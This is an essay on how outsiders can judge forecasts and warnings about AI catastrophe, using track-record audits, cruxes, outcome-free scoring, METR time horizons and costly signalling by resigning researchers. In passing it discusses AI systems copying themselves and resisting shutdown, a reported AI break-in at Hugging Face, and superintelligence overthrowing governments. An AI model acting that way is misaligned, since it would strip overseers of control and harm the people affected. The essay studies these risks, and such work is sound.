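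Forecasters have done better on some other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic about progress. The claim that everyone underestimated AI is therefore fair for its capabilities, especially in mathematics and programming, but not for its effects on the world so far.

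LEAP asked about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. These figures don't show that experts have become less worried since the 12% from 2022, because both the people and the conditions are different. LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public put the chance of that by 2050 at 35%, experts at 62% and superforecasters at 70%, so superforecasters are evidently not complacent about AI in general, whatever they think about extinction.

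Readers of such panels have to check exactly what the panellists were asked. One early LEAP question asked them to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, but the institute at first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. Someone who expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may personally think rapid progress almost impossible. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

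### How to audit a public figure

Few public figures have taken part in a forecasting tournament, so an outsider who wants to judge their predictions has to assemble the track record. A journalist could do this for one person in about a week.

The auditor should choose a period and collect every dated prediction the speaker made in it, including the dull ones, because otherwise the choice of examples decides the result. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. The misses included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd, who looked mainly at surveys and his own forecasts, found that almost everyone had been too cautious. Both tallies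 can be accurate, because loud predictions tend to be bold, but neither can replace a check of the speaker's whole record.

The auditor should write down what would count as success for each prediction before checking what happened. Vague wording makes this hard. The Ledger counts Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, but a generous judge could point to companies that used agents that year. It helps if the judge doesn't know who made the prediction. The auditor records a forecast as unscorable if it has no date or says only that something "could" happen. If the speaker said "likely" without giving a number, the auditor can score the forecast at both 55% and 90% to see whether the choice matters.

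When a forecast is revised, the auditor should keep every version and score each one for as long as it stood. If only the latest version counts, anyone can look prescient by revising the forecast shortly before the answer is known. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that in August the most bullish of these forecasters gave a more advanced milestone, AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, only an even chance of happening before 2029. By November they all expected it in 2027. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and these forecasters publish the date and the reasons each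 time.

Some forecasters have started to audit their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

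An audit should also cover important events that the speaker did not predict. The auditor can list the period's main developments from an independent source and look for anything the speaker said about them beforehand. A commentator who wrote about AI every week and never considered that it might solve famous problems in mathematics has made no scorable mistake, but the audit should record the omission. Todd could have left out his 7%, and including it makes the rest of his audit more believable.

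The last step is to compare the speaker's record with that of a simple rule. Someone who predicts each year that AI will not end the world that year has a perfect record, but anyone could have made the same prediction. The auditor should score "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue" on the same questions, and credit the speaker only with the improvement over those scores. Many experts will earn no credit by this standard, as the tournament's participants found.

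A speaker with a good track record may still lack the skill needed to judge the risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) correctly anticipated chatbots, AI agents and the rough size of the largest training runs. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed, and thinks these matters will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Kokotajlo's record is therefore a good reason to take him seriously about what AI systems will be able to do in two years, but a much weaker reason to accept his view of whether people will keep control of them.

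AI forecasters have the same limitation. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how much less accurate they are on less traditional ones. This uncertainty applies especially to questions about extinction, which are among the least traditional.

### When following the best record makes things worse

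Even complete and accurate records can mislead a community that relies on them. Huang showed this in *Track Records* with a computer simulation. Simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from 0% to 100%. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises their opinion with some random error, and then blends that opinion with the average opinion of the colleagues who have the best records so far. A scientist's record is their average Brier score for predicting the next toss, and everyone can see it. The scientists differ in how large their errors are, how much they rely on colleagues, and how many colleagues they consult.

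Huang compared this group with one whose members ignored each other's opinions. Over 100 rounds, averaged across hundreds of runs, the scientists who listened to the best predictors were less accurate than the ones who listened to nobody. In the group that listened, the most trusted members were also much less likely to be the most accurate.

After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance, and the others adopt their opinions, including their mistakes. Soon everyone believes nearly the same thing, and their records no longer show who the good judges are. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist believes the figure is 70% while another believes it is 72%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004 (0.02²), and it would take more than 8,000 tosses to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

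Huang tried two remedies. The scientists' accuracy improved greatly when they waited 50 rounds before consulting anyone, but only a little when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Waiting is hard in the AI debate, because few important questions are settled each year and many of them depend on the same trend. Luck can easily look like skill over so short a record. If 1,000 commentators guessed the answers to five even-chance questions, about 31 would get all five right.

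The simulation is very simple, and Huang notes that a similar model by other researchers, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to trust, has a better outcome. The damage to track records also comes from experts who follow the most successful forecaster, not from outsiders who only read the records. If many AI researchers adopted Kokotajlo's dates because his earlier predictions were good, their later successes and failures would partly be his. Forecasts that people made before they had a leading forecaster to follow are better evidence of their own judgement.

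### The comparison with earlier technology panics

Some sceptics judge warnings about AI by the record of earlier warnings about technology. They argue that people feared railways, electricity and the millennium bug, and the world survived, so the fear of AI is probably another panic. This is a reasonable way to choose a starting probability, but the examples are less alike than they seem.

Most of these fears were not about the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors thought that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s demanded that companies bury their overhead electric wires, which had killed people. A closer precedent is a 2008 lawsuit alleging that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But that claim came from outside the field, and physicists overwhelmingly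 rejected it. Many of the warnings about AI come from leading people inside the field, and their colleagues are divided.

The millennium bug is the hardest case to score. Many computers stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they might fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years on repairs, and very little went wrong. The warning may have been exaggerated, since countries that had done much less also had few serious failures. Or it may have been correct and prompted repairs that prevented the harm. A warning that prevents harm looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, which makes it hard to score people who are trying to stop what they predict.

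The list of panics is also cherry-picked, because nobody calls a warning a panic once it has come true. A fair count of technical warnings would include the engineers' attempt to stop the *Challenger* launch and Arrhenius's estimate of global warming, but these are never on the list.

A sceptic might count only warnings of human extinction, all of which have failed so far. If each had claimed a 10% chance, about 22 independent warnings would have to fail before the record favoured a forecast of 0% over one of 10% by ten to one. Experts in the technology concerned have issued far fewer than 22 such warnings. The earlier panics are a good reason to start with a low probability when a new alarm comes from people outside a field, but they are weak evidence against a 10% warning from people inside it.

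## Testing forecasts of catastrophe that cannot be scored in time

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to learn from it. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors, but it would confirm the forecast too late to help anyone decide whether to act. No method fully solves this problem, but outsiders can still learn something by asking which nearer events would change a forecaster's estimate, rewarding forecasters in ways that don't depend on the outcome, and getting people who issue warnings to say in advance what would change their minds.

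### How a crux works

A crux is a nearer question whose answer would move a disputed forecast substantially. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down, and she says that her estimate would then rise to 25%. These numbers also determine what she should believe if no such system appears, because her present estimate has to be the average of her two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

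10% = (0.3 × 25%) + (0.7 × estimate if it doesn't happen)

The missing estimate is (10% − 7.5%) ÷ 0.7, or about 3.6%. She is therefore committed to cutting her forecast by almost two-thirds if no such system exists by 2030. If she says its absence would not change her forecast, she is contradicting her own numbers, and an outsider can see this without knowing anything about AI.

The same arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who expects most evidence to make little difference may therefore be reasoning consistently.

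Resolving a crux can also bring two people's forecasts closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely. If the real dispute were like this, outsiders could wait a few years for the two sides to converge.

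### What sceptics and worried experts found when they looked for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues tested that hope in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They found many of these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

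The two groups argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
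|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outthinks people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

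The groups' forecasts moved slightly closer together, but the debate caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. One of the best was whether, before 2030, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would worry somewhat less. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer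 would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The Hugging Face break-in is relevant, but it isn't by itself the demonstration the sceptics were waiting for, because hacking one company is a narrower ability than surviving and spreading without human help.

Each group also expected to learn a lot from its own peers. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such a change would show that surprising new evidence had emerged. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, the group can be slow to react to evidence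 that each member has already seen.

Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median member of each group expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from whether AI speeds up economic growth by 2030. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by then, and the concerned group gave it 10%, but neither group expected such a success to change its estimates of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate would have been slightly lower if AI succeeded. AI's mathematical results of 2026 surprised many people, but these participants' earlier forecasts imply that the results are not strong evidence about extinction. People may, however, react differently to a real event than they expected to.

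The 5% figure applies to one crux at a time, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together. The study also had few participants, and the researchers had picked them because they disagreed. Even so, the result weakens the hope that events before 2030 will settle the matter.

Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the gap either. Each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. So a committee that asked Hinton and LeCun to state each other's case might find that both did it well and still disagreed.

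The deeper differences were about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and started from the observation that cleverer species, such as humans, have often wiped out less clever ones. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But their answers for the next thousand years were fairly close, so much of their disagreement was about timing. Several sceptics also objected to being thought complacent, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

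### Scores that need no outcome

Another approach is to score people against each other's answers instead of against events. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the best-known version, the Bayesian truth serum, in the journal *Science* in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. In its simplest form, the score is:

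score = ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share) + the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average is a geometric mean. The first part rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero if a person predicts the group's answers perfectly and negative otherwise.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the chance of extinction from AI this century is above 5%. They all predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for their answer, and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are about 0.42 and −0.28.

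This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect that belief to be more common than the rest of the group expects, and so should expect the sincere answer to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that answering honestly is the best strategy if the group is large, its members share the same starting assumptions and everyone else answers honestly.

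Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by this score. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody knows the true rate, but the promise of a donation seems unlikely to have made people confess to things they hadn't done.

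Prelec and two other colleagues later used a related idea to find correct answers to factual questions. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so the right answer is more popular than people predict, even if it loses the vote. In their tests, choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer beat majority voting. The method works when some people know the truth and also know that others don't, and no one can be shown to have that kind of knowledge about extinction.

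The truth serum could be more useful for testing claims about what colleagues believe. Jacob Coxon said that senior people at AI companies are more frightened in private than in public. A staff survey scored this way would give employees a reason to admit fear even if they thought few colleagues shared it. The survey would test Coxon's claim about his colleagues, but not whether their fear is justified.

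In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021, forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group. The simplest penalty is the squared gap between the two:

penalty = (your forecast − the other group's median)²

Forecasters can be rewarded for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will conclude. If the groups can't communicate, the best way to predict the other group's answer is usually to think the question through carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute relied on this idea for the distant questions in its 2022 tournament. In an experiment with questions that could later be checked, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes. But the experiment can't show that the method works for extinction, where forecasters have never had feedback.

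Both methods can reward a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 1%, but everyone on the other panel has read the same persuasive essay and the panel's median is 10%. A forecaster who has found the flaw in the essay receives a penalty of 0.0081 for writing 1% and no penalty for writing 10%. The truth serum would give the 40% who said yes in the example the same high score even if one bad argument had convinced them all. The choice of panel also matters. In the tournament, a forecaster trying to match the experts' median would have written 3%, and one trying to match the superforecasters' median would have written 0.38%. An outsider can take a good score as a sign that someone was sincere or careful, but not as evidence that the group was right.

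### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Public figures rarely submit forecasts for scoring, but they do revise their views in public. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. He accepts that AI has done best where answers are easy to check and has shown little sign of asking deep questions, but he argues that AI research consists largely of problems whose answers are easy to check.

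Patel deserves credit for being open about having changed his mind. His revision also shows why it is more useful for people to state beforehand what would change their minds. For a year and a half he had argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, and he still does in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). An outsider waiting for that obstacle to disappear would have missed his change of mind, which came from a new view of how far AI research can get through persistence and combining known ideas. He would help his audience now by naming a result in 2027 that would move him back towards his old view.

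Later that month Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance that AI improving itself will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts are much easier to test than a p(doom). If 2029 arrives without such systems, the likelihood ratio will be at least 1.6 in Erdil's favour, because Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it at most 50%. If the systems do arrive, the ratio will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour. An outsider who initially found the two equally credible would then favour Erdil by at least 62% to 38%, or Kokotajlo by at least 71% to 29%. By comparison, ten years without a catastrophe would favour a 1%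 forecast over a 10% forecast by a ratio of only 1.1.

But the answer will mainly show who understood the pace of AI progress. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well very powerful AI would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice, so Kokotajlo could be right about the date but wrong about the danger. He also expects humans to lose control only if nobody substantially slows the AI companies down.

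### METR's time horizons as an indicator both sides can watch

For disputes about pace, the most closely watched indicator is METR's "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined as the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that an AI completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. In the basic version it fits a curve of this form:

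chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the doubling time was about 110 days and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring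 philosophical arguments.

People who expected rapid progress forecast the software results fairly well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, after a model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. The forecast now looks better than she thought, but the comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks.

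People on this side have also expected too much progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by then, but that progress had been slower. Others expected too little. Lifland and colleagues admit that even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up AI research as much as it apparently had by November 2026. They took that speed-up from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which outsiders can't fully check because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. If the estimate is correct, the people most worried about rapid progress failed to predict it, though it should have surprised those who expected slower progress even more.

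Sceptics can point to the models' results on the judgement tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan had argued against basing policy on extinction estimates, told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. That fits his outlook, but he said it after the results were out, so it deserves less credit than a forecast recorded beforehand.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more testable objection. Using figures on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI, he calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing. Tasks inside a company are messier than METR's, so a large gap is not surprising and doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But Naam is right that a horizon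 of 27 hours doesn't mean a company can hand any 27-hour job to AI.

Statistical checks give outsiders another reason to watch the trend more than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times barely affects the doubling time, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to about 62 hours. The trend also needs careful reading, because equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

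The indicator is still useful for the coming year. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to about 270 by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. If they double every 131 days, the older rate, they will reach about 185 hours. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate should predict more than 270 hours, and someone who expects current methods to stall should predict far less than 185. Both should write down their figures now and agree that the comparison won't count if METR changes its tasks, unless it scores the same models on both the old and new tasks.

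### Two questions for any speaker

An outsider who has only a few minutes with a speaker should ask, "What would you expect to see within a year if you are right?" The answer should have a date, be something other people can check, and be something the speaker's opponents think less likely. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. This prediction is dated and easy to check, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and so presumably expects these things too. If they happen, an outsider will learn little about which man to believe.

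Paul Christiano has given a bolder forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. If nobody does and the year passes without it, Christiano will have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.67, while a sceptic who had said 2% will have given it 0.98. The sceptic would win by a ratio of about 1.5. That is a modest penalty for Christiano, but it would come after one year instead of in 2100. If the companies do slow down, the forecast doesn't apply and nobody should score it.

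The other question is, "What would lower your estimate?" Someone who offers reassurance should instead say what would lower their confidence that AI is safe. Many speakers will name a policy, such as a treaty or a pause. That is a fair answer, but the outsider should then ask for a finding about AI itself, because a policy could lower the risk without showing whether the speaker had judged the danger correctly. A speaker who says no finding could lower the estimate has also ruled out any finding that could raise it, since today's estimate is the average of the possible later ones. If the speaker does name a finding, the outsider should write it down, ask how likely the speaker thinks it is, and repeat the questions in a year.

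## Weighing what the speaker stands to gain or lose

Even when a speaker names a date and a finding that would change their mind, outsiders can't see whether the speaker believes what they say. But outsiders can often find out what the speaker gave up or gained by saying it. Economists have studied what such facts reveal since the 1970s, and scholars of war and diplomacy have extended their work because governments also bluff.

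### What a free statement is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up the same to make it whether it is true or false. Most of the AI debate is cheap talk, including Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and LeCun's statements that he is unconcerned. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things.

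Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1. A legislator thinks every value is equally likely and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A scientist knows the number but wants rules 0.1 stricter than that. If the legislator took the scientist's figures at face value, the scientist would overstate the danger by 0.1. The legislator would expect this and subtract 0.1, the scientist would then add more, and precise figures would soon mean nothing.

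The scientist can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The legislator then sets the strictness at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the scientist wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by reporting one range rather than the other. If the scientist wanted rules at least 0.25 stricter than the legislator did, the legislator would learn nothing from anything the scientist said.

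The model assumes that the legislator knows how far the scientist's wishes differ from their own, which an outsider rarely does. But it explains why statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. A scientist who wants strict rules says the danger is high when it is anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and says it is low only when it is under 0.3. The pattern is reversed for a speaker who wants lax rules, so an outsider learns more from an admission of danger by someone who fears regulation than from the same words by a campaigner for strict rules.

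### When an act separates honest speakers from bluffers

Speakers who want more credibility than cheap talk allows can do something expensive. Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when this succeeds, using the example of job applicants. A degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. For a warning, the condition is:

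cost to an honest speaker < value of being believed < cost to a bluffer

A bluffer here is someone who issues a warning without believing it. Suppose convincing the public is worth 10 to either kind of speaker, and some act takes 6 from an honest speaker and 14 from a bluffer. Overall, the honest speaker gains 4 by doing it and the bluffer loses 4, so only honest speakers do it, and an outsider who sees the act can infer that the speaker is sincere.

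The same sacrifice is weaker evidence of honesty when the speaker has more to gain. If convincing the public were worth 20, perhaps because a share offering was a few weeks away, the honest speaker would gain a net 14 and the bluffer a net 6. Both would make the sacrifice, so it wouldn't help outsiders tell them apart.

A sacrifice doesn't show that a speaker is sincere, however painful it is, if an honest and a dishonest speaker would lose equally by making it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that a credible signal must be one that a hypothetical dishonest sender would lose by sending, even if an honest sender loses nothing. Resigning can meet this condition. Someone who thinks the work is harmless would lose a well-paid job they like. An employee who believes the company is endangering the world would lose less, because the work has become hard to bear and they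 may doubt that the company's shares will be worth much in ten years anyway.

### Four ways to pay

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four types, according to when the sender bears the loss and whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these types to AI.

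| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens later | Building expensive facilities for testing AI systems |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks a promise | Promising in public to test and evaluate models |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Keeping up an account of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but the sender recovers some of it by following through | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

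Quek's example of a reducible cost is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing was a nuisance, but it is not wasted if they leave. This type of cost suits warnings particularly well, because money spent on defences against a danger is worth more if the danger arrives. A company that believes its warning expects to recover some of the value of that spending, while a bluffer expects to lose it. The test fails if the defences also help sell products, as interpretable models might.

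Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged whether it would carry out the threat. Sunk costs, tied hands and installments made the threat more believable than a free statement only when they were large. Reducible costs did so even when they were small. The experiment shows what convinces an audience, which may differ from what distinguishes real threats from bluffs.

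Most research on costly signals concerns threats. A government that threatens war controls whether it carries out the threat, so an adversary mainly needs to know whether the government means it. An AI researcher who predicts a catastrophe has very little control over what happens next, so the prediction could be wrong even if the researcher is completely sincere.

### Why sincerity is not accuracy

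In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October. This was expensive, and nobody could reasonably doubt their sincerity.

The weight a sincere warning deserves depends on how well sincere people judge the danger. Suppose AI insiders conclude that there is danger 80% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. If an outsider is certain that a speaker is sincere, the likelihood ratio for the warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2.

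Now suppose that half of the speakers would say "danger" regardless, for money or attention. The probability of hearing a warning becomes:

if the danger is real: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

if it is not: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. An outsider who started at 1% would end at about 1.3% after this warning, or at 2% if the speaker had proved their sincerity. No sacrifice by the speaker could raise the figure above 2%, because the remaining doubt is about the insiders' judgement.

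Proof of sincerity is more useful when the speaker is in a position to know. If insiders concluded there was danger only 10% of the time when there was none, a sincere warning would be 8 times as likely when the danger was real as when it wasn't. The same share of bluffers would cut that ratio to about 1.6. A personal sacrifice by the speaker therefore adds most to a claim about what they saw at work, where honest witnesses are seldom wrong, and least to a forecast of extinction.

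In a company with thousands of employees, a single sincere resignation is also weak evidence, and the rate of departures is more informative. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. A few unusually anxious people could not account for so large a loss, but OpenAI's turn towards commercial products could, and Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as it happened. They may have left because they thought the work had become futile, which is compatible with many views about how likely a catastrophe is.

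### What three resigners gave up

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees there must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He could have waited two more months, taken the shares and then published the same thread. A bluffer would probably have waited, so the timing is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. Even if he had another reason to leave, it would not explain why he left before his shares vested.

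Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. It is hard to say which way this biases him. If frightening stories make investors think AI is powerful, his shares gain value, and if they lead to a slowdown, his shares probably lose value. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that people inside the company sometimes fear OpenAI and China too much. Both remarks weaken or complicate the case for alarm, and someone trying to cause as much alarm as possible would have left them out.

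David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October with an essay in The Atlantic saying the company was moving too fast to take the care he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

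Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, and many readers assumed he had already made his money. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his essay, collects their reactions. Some wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Others suspected the essay was guerrilla marketing for OpenAI's share offering. One defender replied that attacks on hypocrisy only silence people, because in America those without money do not dare to tell the truth.

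The disclosure rule is good and would most help honest people who resign. The defender is also right that people who have made their fortune lose less by speaking out, so their resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity, but they also have less reason to lie for money.

Robinson is most persuasive when he writes that in all his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or the control of financial risk. If that gave a false picture of the company, OpenAI could embarrass him by naming a few such people. That risk makes the passage persuasive regardless of what he gave up. Anyone, including people who cannot afford to resign, can take the same kind of risk by making a claim that an opponent could easily refute.

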